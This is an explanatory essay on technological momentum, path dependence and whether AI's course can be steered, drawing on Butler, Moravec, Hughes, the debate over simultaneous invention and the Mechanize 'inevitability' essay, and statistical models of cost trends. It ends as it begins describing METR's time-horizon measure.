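# Can a Fast-Moving Technology Be Redirected? How to Judge Momentum and Path Dependence in Computing and AI

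## The claim that fast-moving technology cannot be steered

Historians, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far people choose the direction in which a technology develops. The claim at one end of this debate is that some technologies advance so fast, and become so necessary to their users, that nobody can stop or redirect them. Some writers now make this claim about computing and artificial intelligence (AI). It is more than 160 years old, and even its earliest form combined the speed of a technology with people's dependence on it, although the two need not go together.

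### Butler's machines

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, an English writer later known as a novelist, had signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He thought they evolved according to their usefulness to people, as living things evolve by natural selection. He saw the advance from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the day, as far quicker than any among animals or plants. He predicted that machines would eventually be supreme and that people would live under them as horses and dogs live under people, domesticated and on the whole kindly treated.

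Butler wanted every machine destroyed at once. If that was impossible, he argued, then "the mischief is already done" and human servitude has begun. But being unable to destroy all machines shows only that people cannot do without them. It does not show whether people could build different machines, or build the same ones later, a question Butler did not raise.

Butler came closer to this claim in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. In a later preface, he recalled that the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The chapter *The Book of the Machines* contains a treatise by a fictional scholar who fears no existing machine, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". The scholar wants people to check the movement "while we can still check it", so he thinks steering is possible for a while. He argues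 that the chance will pass because people depend on machines and compete with them. A people stripped of its machines and mechanical knowledge would, he says, die out in six weeks. He adds that the population has grown because of steam, so suddenly withdrawing it would bring anarchy, and that anyone who neglects machinery falls behind competitors who do not.

In the novel, the country acts on the treatise. The chapter *The Colleges of Unreason* describes a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that reportedly killed half the population. The victors wrecked the complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books. They banned machines invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they chose after long argument over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used. The ban held, and centuries later the surviving machines were museum pieces that no sane person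 would have thought of bringing back. But the anti-machinists had won by using every known improvement in warfare and inventing new weapons. The novel is not evidence of what real societies can do, but Butler had noticed that a group trying to halt a technology may need that same technology to defeat its opponents.

### Moravec's curve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a similar picture more than a century later and put numbers to it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) matched generations of robots to stages of animal evolution. The best robots of the day resembled simple invertebrates, and later ones would have the abilities of reptiles, then of mammals that learn, then of primates, and finally of humans. He expected cheap calculation to drive this progress. He estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of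 the twentieth century, or about one doubling every two years. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) reported that the pace had quickened. The computing power that a given sum would buy had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s.

To turn this into a date, Moravec estimated how much computing would match a human brain, starting from the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes roughly ten detections a second in each of about a million small regions of the image. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina does work equal to about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, so he scaled this up to roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. A typical personal computer in 1999 was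 a million times slower. Moravec expected the gap to close in 30 or 40 years and robots with human intellect to arrive by 2040.

A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so 30 to 40 years allows 18 to 24 months for each. That is slower than the yearly doubling Moravec reported for the 1990s. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold since 1991, but that adds only three or four doublings. The forecast therefore depends much more on continued doubling than on the brain estimate.

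Neither essay discusses whether anyone could halt or change this course. Moravec comes closest when he remarks that humans would still help write the laws for companies with no human staff. His figures describe a trend, but they are not evidence that people are powerless over it. The trend is also in computing, and robotics did not simply follow. Moravec recounts that computers outran the early forecasts while robots fell far short of theirs. Cheaper computing made many robots possible, but customers still decided which ones survived. By the late 1990s some mobile factory robots worked well technically, yet buyers lost interest because every change of route needed a scarce and expensive programmer. Only about 10,000 such robots were at work worldwide.

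### Momentum in electric power

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that technologies become hard to redirect mainly because of the capital, organisations, skills and habits that gather around them, rather than because of their speed. He called a mature technical system's resistance to a change of course "technological momentum". His main case was electric power between 1880 and 1930, the subject of his book *Networks of Power* (1983).

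Much about electric power was undecided in its early years. Thomas Edison built on direct current, which flows one way, but the industry later switched to alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, an essay on his book, both routes posed hard technical problems, and engineers might have made direct current work with the right breakthroughs. Finance, the press, engineering schools and researchers' attention all helped decide the outcome. Nobody can rerun the contest, so the claim that direct current could have succeeded rests on judgement.

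The comparison between cities is firmer because the different outcomes actually happened. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares London with Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and low costs. In greater London, 65 utilities ran 70 generating stations, with 49 types of supply system, 10 frequencies and 24 voltage levels for distribution. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another to light an office and a third to read at home in the evening.

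The two cities had much the same knowledge and equipment, but politics gave them very different electricity systems. Hughes found that neither the science nor the machines were worse in Britain. British physics was strong, the universities taught comparable courses, and the small stations were well designed and used American and German equipment as well as British. But Parliament had passed a series of laws on electricity supply since 1882. These laws kept systems inside the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, because a local government could not regulate or buy a network that ran beyond its own territory. Engineers complained at the time that most of these boundaries were medieval and had been drawn by the Church.

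Society shapes a young system, but as the system matures it increasingly shapes society too. Engineers have learned one way of solving problems, factories make parts for it, and banks have lent against it. Government agencies, professional societies and schools have organised themselves around it. The equipment itself lasts for decades, and *Building on Momentum*, published by Paprika!, includes a passage from Hughes arguing that durable objects carry into the future the social choices that went into their design. London's patchwork of electricity systems, a product of local politics, held back the city's industry while Chicago's output grew quickly.

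Hughes saw the same thing on a smaller scale in the career of Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for ships. Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a line of products in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. Several times he had to found a new company to get a new device made.

### Neither fate nor free choice

Momentum is a position between two older ones, one of which is technological determinism. That term covers two claims that are often made together. Hughes defines it as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in the essay *Momentum*, adds the claim that the advance of science settles which technologies appear. Only the second claim bears on whether technology can be steered, because someone can believe that computers will transform working life and still believe that people choose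 which computers to build. The deterministic claim at issue is that people's choices do not affect which technologies appear, or roughly in what order.

The opposite position is the social construction of technology. Its supporters hold that many designs are usually possible and that social groups decide which one wins. Their standard example is the bicycle of the late nineteenth century. Sports riders, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things, and makers built different machines for them. No single design was best, and the groups' relative power determined which survived.

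Hughes's view differs from both because it makes the answer depend on the age of the system. Constructionists are roughly right about young technologies, but a mature one can look as the determinists describe it, although people made it that way. FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* describes systems as ending up "virtually inert and beyond deliberate human control". Feenberg is more careful and writes that even political authorities have trouble steering them. The electrical history supports only the weaker version, in which other paths become much harder to reach, and a person can try to estimate how much harder.

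The belief that a technology's direction is inevitable can also matter whether or not it is true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people think it does, and that has consequences. For example, a minister who believes the direction is fixed has no reason to try to change it.

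### Speed, momentum and the other terms

A trajectory is the path along which a technology keeps improving. It is defined by what engineers are improving, such as calculations per dollar, and how fast they are improving it.

Path dependence means that early events, sometimes small ones, affect which outcome people reach later. Feenberg's example is the private car in the United States. Car travel led to distant suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, and going back is no longer practical because the dense cities that buses and trolleys served are gone. Feenberg defines path dependence as the loss of any way back, but this definition is stronger than it needs to be, because history can influence an outcome that people can still change.

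Lock-in is the narrower condition in which each user would be worse off switching to another technology alone, even if all would be better off switching together. For example, if a suburb has no bus service, a household that gives up its car has no way to get to work. If the whole suburb gave up its cars, there might be enough riders to support a bus line. One possible cause of this coordination problem is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

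Delay changes only when people reach an outcome, while redirection changes the outcome itself, but delay can lead to redirection. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that scales up a technology which may turn out to be harmful. The firm cannot undo the scaling, and it may care less about the harm than the public does. People learn about the danger partly from the scaling and partly as time passes. The regulator's best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, which the regulator revises as news comes in. The cap delays the technology, and it also redirects it if the news is bad and the technology stops at a lower level than it would otherwise have reached. The model assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, so it shows why delay might be worthwhile but not whether anyone can impose it.

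Speed and momentum are easy to confuse. In physics momentum is mass times velocity, and as FreedomLab points out, a slow oil tanker and a fast bullet can both have a lot of it. To judge whether a technology can change course, it is better to consider mass and speed separately. Moravec's doublings measure only speed, and leave out the mass of factories, careers and loans that a change of direction would upset. When few such commitments have built up around a technology, people may be able to redirect it easily even while it is improving fast. Robert Fulton, who had made steamboats a success on the Hudson, had similar boats built for the Mississippi, but by 1818 local builders had replaced them with lighter boats for shallow water. Centralised power generation is the reverse case, because it changes slowly but is hard to redirect. Feenberg notes that the industry stays with huge generators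 although small-scale sources are proving efficient.

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit, which in modern processors has billions of tiny switches. Some chips do many kinds of calculation one after another, but AI developers mostly use chips that do a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with rules for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Software sets the numbers during training, when it runs through a great many examples and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve.

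Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, unlike Moravec's instructions per second, which are a rate. A company that ran 10,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would use about 86 septillion operations, a number with 26 digits. It could reach the same total with twice as many chips in half the time.

Using these terms, you can judge a trajectory in six steps. The order matters because you can't identify what holds a direction in place, or who could change it, until you know which change is meant.

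1. Say which change is in question: whether people build the technology at all, when, in what order relative to others, in what form, or who uses it and how.
2. Measure the trend, and how much it usually fluctuates.
3. Find what holds the present direction in place.
4. Compare past technologies that people stopped, slowed or turned.
5. Find who could change the direction, and how long they have.
6. Put a probability on the change.

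## Deciding which change is in question

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether anyone can change its direction, because they have different changes in mind. One may mean stopping AI altogether, while the other means getting companies to build tools that help workers instead of replacing them. The first step is to say which of five things an intervention would alter:

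1. Whether people build the technology at all.
2. When they build it.
3. In what order it arrives relative to other technologies, such as whether a defence exists before the weapon it guards against.
4. What form it takes. London and Chicago, for example, made very different electricity systems out of much the same equipment.
5. Who uses it, and how.

A technology can be fixed at one level of change and open at another. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, gives the example of the wheel in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya. Inventing the wheel did not decide how people there would use it. They put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Yet when the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century, they found no carts, wagons or potter's wheels.

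The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar distinction in an extract that Gizmodo published. Some tinkerer will eventually build a prototype of almost any device that can work, but few devices become widely accepted. Kelly thinks "inevitable" means something substantial only when a device does.

The levels also interact. Suppose a government holds back a weapon for three years, and engineers need two years to finish a defence against it. The delay changes the weapon's date and also reverses the order in which the two arrive.

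### The case for a fixed course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the strongest recent case that people cannot choose their technological future. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They hold that much the same technologies will arrive "in roughly the same order" whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

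In their main conclusion, Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, because it cannot yet do everything, but expect systems that replace workers to win in the long run. Many people hope instead that AI will assist workers and never make them obsolete. Barnett and colleagues illustrate their view with cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, so the number of people limits the number of clean rooms. A factory could make a thousand robots, which could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

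The claim covers whether technologies are developed, in what order and in what form, but not when, since the authors accept that people can delay a technology. They also accept that people may be able to regulate its use. They apply the claim fully only to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which is how they explain apparent exceptions such as nuclear power and human cloning.

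Their historical evidence is that inventions depend on earlier inventions, separate inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, and isolated civilisations develop similar inventions. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier essay on the same theme, includes a stricter test, which is to rerun history and see whether the same inventions arise in roughly the same relative order. Nobody can do that, so all the evidence is indirect, and each piece is more relevant to some levels than to others.

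Dependence between inventions settles part of the order in which they appear. Nobody could have invented the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric lighting before people could generate electricity. But this fixes the order only between an invention and the things it needs. If there are two lines of five inventions, and each invention needs only the one before it in its own line, people could produce the ten in 252 different orders. Drago makes the same point with weapons, noting that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields.

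Incentives might still determine which of those 252 orders occurs, and Barnett and colleagues rely on incentives as well as physics. But people can change incentives. Governments and investors funded renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and Drago argues that this funding made it competitive. Barnett and colleagues could reply that cheap solar power would have come eventually anyway. That would defend their view about whether technologies arrive, but it would give up their view about the order in which they do.

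### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium, which passes an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a mineral. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in preparation, for an almost identical design.

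In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented about 150 cases of several people independently making the same discovery or invention, and in 1961 Robert Merton found 261, according to the writer Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton concluded that this was the normal pattern, and that a discovery made by only one person was the exception that needed explaining. Kelly (2010) recounts that Ogburn and Thomas found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

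Simultaneous invention is good evidence about whether a technology will appear. If Hall had died in childhood, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence about the form a technology will take. Hall and Héroult used the same method, but lists of simultaneous inventions include only people who arrived at the same thing, so they can't show how often people solve the same problem in different ways. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, adds that people forget the alternatives that lost, so the path taken looks like the only one. The lists don't show how a technology will be used. Five people could claim to have invented the steamboat, but local builders still decided that boats for the Mississippi should be lighter than Fulton's.

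In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) argues that people who cite these lists are answering the wrong question. Bell and Gray could both invent a telephone because they had learned much the same things about electricity. Their near tie shows that neither man was indispensable, but it does not show that the knowledge was bound to exist. Mokyr instead asks whether other cultures would have developed the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He thinks events could have gone differently at three points: people might not have acquired the knowledge, might not have turned it into a technique, or might not have chosen that technique over others.

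Nobody can check Mokyr's answer, and it matters less for AI than for the light bulb. Many people already have the knowledge that goes into current AI, so the first of his contingencies is mostly settled. The other two are still open, because people have yet to decide which systems to make from that knowledge and which to adopt.

Simultaneous invention also creates the impression that inventions appear as soon as they can, but they can come decades or centuries later when few people are looking for them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did come quickly. Barnett and colleagues say that enough computing power to train it became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it in 2022. But according to (Roughly) Daily, the ingredients of the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Mokyr lists wheelbarrows, spectacles,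 barbed wire and anaesthesia as things that earlier societies could have made if anyone had thought of them. Drago adds an ancient Greek device for tracking the heavens, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

### How often inventors duplicate one another

Lists of famous cases cannot show how common simultaneous invention is, because they leave out inventions that had only one inventor. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that try to measure the rate. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Some 63% had been beaten to publication at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had been beaten so far on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

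Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit a finished structure in a shared database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same one. This happened with 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017. The rate is much lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so officials had to rule when two applicants claimed the same invention. They made 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the successful applications from the relevant years.

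These rates measure near ties, but it is more useful to know the chance that somebody would have got there eventually, which Clancy estimates with a simple calculation. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is *p* in each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% or 3%, the chance that an idea is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. So if one scientist drops a typical idea, probably nobody else will publish it within two decades.

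The result is much different for important ideas, because more people pursue them. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that two teams solved at once also earned more citations over five years, 26 against 17. Clancy supposes that someone else might have a 10% chance each year of discovering an important idea, in which case the chance that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%.

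The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same from year to year, and Clancy offers the 10% only as an illustration. There is also little direct evidence on later rediscovery, because researchers usually stop working on something when they learn that it has already been done. Clancy uses patent examiners' reasons for rejecting applications to put reinvention at no more than about 8% of patents per decade, but does not place much weight on the figure.

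Even so, the pattern supports Barnett and colleagues on the question they care about most. Governments and companies can see that advanced AI would be valuable, so many people are working on it and none of them is essential. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and Drago suggests that AI has depended on some of these. He says most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT, whose release set off the current investment boom, to succeed.

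### What isolation shows

Comparing isolated societies is the closest we can get to rerunning history. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had been isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies nevertheless had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, bureaucracies and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

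The comparison does show that some broad inventions are hard to avoid, but how hard depends on how broadly they are described. Several societies invented writing, so writing in general looks likely to appear, but writing on clay does not, because the Egyptians wrote on papyrus and the Chinese on bamboo strips, as the authors mention. Inventions also appeared at different times in different societies. In 1519 Spain had ocean-going ships and the Aztecs did not. If the Aztecs had had them too, the two societies might have met in Europe instead.

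Drago's example of the wheel is the hardest case for the idea that there is one efficient method. Some historians say the pre-Columbian Americas had no carts because they had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that the Aztecs could have used wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods on the animals' backs. A defender of the idea could answer that Mesoamericans would have built carts if left alone for a few more centuries. That may be so, but the Spanish conquest ended any chance of finding out, and no evidence could disprove the claim if its defenders can always ask for a few more centuries.

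Separations in modern science have been shorter and better recorded. The First World War split scientists into two camps, and Clancy describes a study of the split by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The researchers translated paper titles into English and measured how closely each resembled the most similar titles from its own country, from allied countries and from the enemy. Before 1914, American papers resembled those of Germany and its allies about as much as they resembled each other. The gap between these two similarities then widened every year until the war ended, and it did not fully close afterwards.

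So scientists who lose touch soon start working on different things. The war may have caused some of this directly, since each side had its own military problems. A title shows only what people were studying, so the finding concerns the order and direction of research. Four years is too short to show whether the two sides would eventually have reached the same results.

The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how the Soviet Union's collapse affected American mathematicians. Andrey Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow over four decades, and Americans had done far less work in its fields than you would expect from the size of their profession. Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

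After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers far more often, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Clancy suggests that either the most important Soviet ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain or Americans had found them independently. Either way, the separation would have kept many particular results from each side without making its mathematics unrecognisable.

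### Where the disagreement lies

In a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy weighs such evidence as a whole. He starts with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's belief that life would take a radically different course if it could be rewound and run again. Much about technology suggests that it would too. Inventors make new things by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A hundred components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. People explore these combinations haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it.

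Clancy thinks Gould's picture goes too far when applied to technology, because the useful combinations may be few, people can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, while the major paradigms will tend to turn up eventually. He expects policies that steer technology to make a large difference.

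Clancy and Barnett and colleagues therefore largely agree about whether and when a technology will be developed, but disagree about the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take. The choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them is a question of form. The examples of Hall and Héroult and the Aztecs don't address that question, so Barnett and colleagues' position on it rests almost entirely on their economic argument about clean rooms.

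Drago disputes that argument. He expects a large market for AI that keeps people employable, because workers facing replacement will pay for it. There are more individual customers than companies, so the makers of such tools could learn and improve faster. He also wants developers to build AI that is superhuman in narrow fields and leaves people in charge overall. He admits that he cannot guarantee any of this will work. In 2025 he could also point to unreliable AI agents, but they have improved greatly since. His most useful point may be that a turn towards assistance would be much easier early than late, because once many people have lost their jobs they can no longer pay for tools.

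Drago objects that nobody could prove the historical argument wrong. If a technology arrives late or never, Barnett and colleagues can say that it did not offer a decisive advantage. They could answer this objection by judging the advantage from what people expected at the time, and only then checking what happened. Richard Seed's prediction about human cloning failed a test of this kind. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that Seed called cloning inevitable in 1998 because someone else would do it if he did not. Barnett and colleagues would reply that the benefits of cloning come too slowly for it to count.

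Another objection is that the argument treats humanity's capacity to act together as constant. Governments might get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them, perhaps with the help of AI. One possible reply is that this improvement would have to come before the technology does, and that the temptation to break an agreement grows with the potential gain. The historical examples don't settle this, because none of them involves a society that was trying to coordinate and getting better at it.

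Even if an outcome is inevitable, people can still influence how it comes about. The pseudonymous writer keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of the determinist argument but rejects its conclusion. On this view, Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while the independence of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, how fast AI arrives affects how much time people have to prepare, and anyone who speeds it up is making a choice.

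That also answers one of Drago's complaints. He remarks that people who truly believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to work for it, yet the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The invitation is consistent with believing that automation is inevitable, because the essay's writers think automation will bring medical cures and great wealth, and they want these sooner.

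Mechanize has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Drago suspects that talk of inevitability helps it recruit. Drago also has an interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI to work on behalf of individual people. Neither interest makes an argument wrong. Hall and Héroult found the same process in the same year, and that is true regardless of who cites it. But an interest is a reason to look harder at what an author has chosen, such as which features of Aztec life to list, and to search for cases the author left out.

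The Mechanize claim would be easier to judge if it included a level, a description and a date. Someone might predict, for instance, that by 2040 companies in at least three countries will sell software that does an accountant's whole job without supervision, even if the United States bans it. Anyone who thinks people can steer AI towards assisting workers could make a rival forecast, such as that most accounting firms will still have accountants directing the software.

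## Measuring how steady the trend is

A forecast for 2040 usually extends a trend, so the second step is to measure the trend and how much it fluctuates. A technology that gets a fifth cheaper every year on average will still have years when its price falls by less. To judge whether a tax, a treaty or a shortage has changed its course, we need to know how long a run of such years chance alone could produce.

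### Drift and noise

The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he later forecast a doubling every two years. Many other technologies improve at a fairly steady percentage rate, though most do so far more slowly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and Japanese beer, to test how well such trends predict future costs.

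They use the natural logarithm of cost because a constant percentage fall in cost lowers the logarithm by the same amount each year. A drop of 0.10 in the logarithm is a fall of about 10% in cost, and a drop of 0.50 is a fall of about 39%. They assume the logarithm follows a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's value equals the previous year's plus an average yearly change (the drift) and a random shock (the noise).

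The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats every departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk, nothing pulls the cost back to the line. If a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than expected this year, the best forecast for every later year also rises by 20%, and the drift stays the same. So a sudden jump in cost doesn't by itself mean that a technology has started to improve at a different rate.

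Farmer and Lafond tested the idea on past data. For a given starting date, they estimated a technology's drift and noise from its previous five yearly changes, forecast its cost, and compared the forecast with what happened. They did this for every technology and starting date the records allowed, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, at about the rate a random walk implies. Some technologies changed course, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

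The result makes trends look a little more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Their test therefore shows that trends tend to continue among technologies that turned out to improve.

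They also derived a formula for how far a forecast is likely to miss:

spread = *K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the noise, meaning the standard deviation of past yearly changes, *t* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The *t* under the root accounts for shocks that accumulate over time. The *t*²/*m* accounts for error in the estimated drift, which adds up year after year. A longer record reduces the error in the drift but not the uncertainty from future shocks.

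### Testing for a trend break

Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of transistor costs, which give 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the cost fell by 0.50 a year on average, with a *K* of 0.24. The five-year forecast is a fall of 2.5 in the logarithm, which would leave a transistor at about a twelfth of its starting cost. The spread of that forecast is 0.24 × √(5 + 25/37), or about 0.57.

Suppose the logarithm falls by only 1.0, so a transistor still costs 37% of what it did. The forecast is then off by 1.5, or about 2.6 spreads. If nothing had changed, a miss that large in either direction would happen only about 1% of the time, so this looks like a trend break.

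But the formula assumes that one year's shock has no bearing on the next, and in practice good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond measure it with a number θ, which is zero when the shocks are unrelated. The spread becomes *K* × √(*A*/(1 + θ²)), where

*A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

They found that with θ at zero, the formula predicted average squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, the predictions matched the real errors well. This value raises the five-year spread for transistors from 0.57 to 0.75, so the same slump is now 2.0 spreads from the forecast. A miss that large would happen by chance about 5% of the time, which makes the evidence for a break borderline.

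The right value of θ for transistors alone is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's direct estimate is 0.19, which would put the miss at 2.3 spreads, but they warn that such estimates are unreliable because most of the records are short. Also, among 53 technologies whose trends had not changed, you would expect two or three to miss by at least two spreads just by chance, so picking out the worst performer afterwards does not test whether its trend has broken.

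By the same arithmetic, a real change can take years to become visible. If a policy halved the rate at which transistors got cheaper, the gap from the old trend would take about four years to reach two spreads on the simple formula and about eight years with θ at 0.63. Solar panel costs vary more relative to how fast they fall, with a drift of 0.10 a year and a *K* of 0.15. With 33 years of past data, the gap from halving their rate would never reach two spreads, because the uncertainty about the old drift grows almost as fast as the gap. So a cost curve that looks undisturbed a few years after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention failed.

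### If production drives cost

Moore's law treats cost as a function of time. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, treats it as a function of experience, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well.

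This is because the total number of units made usually grows at a steady rate. If that total doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then cost also falls at a steady rate of about 10% a year, and nobody could tell from the record whether time or production was responsible. The two laws make different predictions only when production growth changes a lot.

However, Moore's law and Wright's law have very different implications for steering. If cumulative production has been growing by 40% a year and cost falling by about 10% a year, withdrawing a government subsidy might slow production growth to 10% a year. Under Moore's law, cost would keep falling at the same rate, and after ten years the product would cost about a third of what it did. Under Wright's law, cost would fall by only 3% a year and would still be about three quarters of its old level after ten years. If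 growth in production causes the fall in cost, as Wright's law can be read to imply, whoever directs demand also directs the cost trend, and a government can speed up one technology relative to its rivals by buying it early. Drago's argument that subsidies made renewable energy competitive depends on a similar causal link.

Production may not be the whole cause of falling costs. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs may drive production instead of the other way round, a problem Lafond and colleagues leave aside. They also mention studies that found large improvements in technologies that companies had hardly begun to produce. Research, larger factories and cheaper materials lower costs too. Lafond and colleagues say Wright's law can guide policy if experience does cause costs to fall. The best evidence that it does would come from cases where demand changed suddenly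 for some outside reason, such as a war or a change of government, and the cost trend then changed too.

### Why a steady line can reflect choice

The chip industry worked hard to keep Moore's law steady, though people often take its steadiness as a sign that nobody was steering it. From the early 1990s American chipmakers published a shared roadmap, which became international by the end of the decade. It set out, up to 15 years ahead, how small the features on a chip should be and what equipment and materials would be needed to make them. Companies that made lenses or chemicals could therefore invest years in advance, knowing what their customers would want and when. The industry published the last edition in 2016.

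The research effort behind the trend also grew. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divides chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could employ. By this estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of transistors grew by about 35% a year throughout, while progress per researcher fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

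If progress is proportional to effort, as their measure implies, the research effort of the early 1970s would now raise the number of transistors by about 2% a year instead of 35%. The 2% figure is probably too low, because researchers duplicate one another's work and a smaller group would waste less. Even so, the line was straight because companies kept spending more, and it would have bent if they had stopped increasing their spending.

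This doesn't mean that anyone could easily have changed the trend. A single chipmaker that fell behind the roadmap would have lost customers to those that kept up, so each had a strong reason to keep spending. The record shows that the trend depended on decisions, but not whether the people making them could have decided otherwise. Even when one measure of a technology rises steadily, others may not. Transistor counts kept rising after chips' clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s.

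### How METR measures AI

The nearest thing to Moore's law in AI is a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

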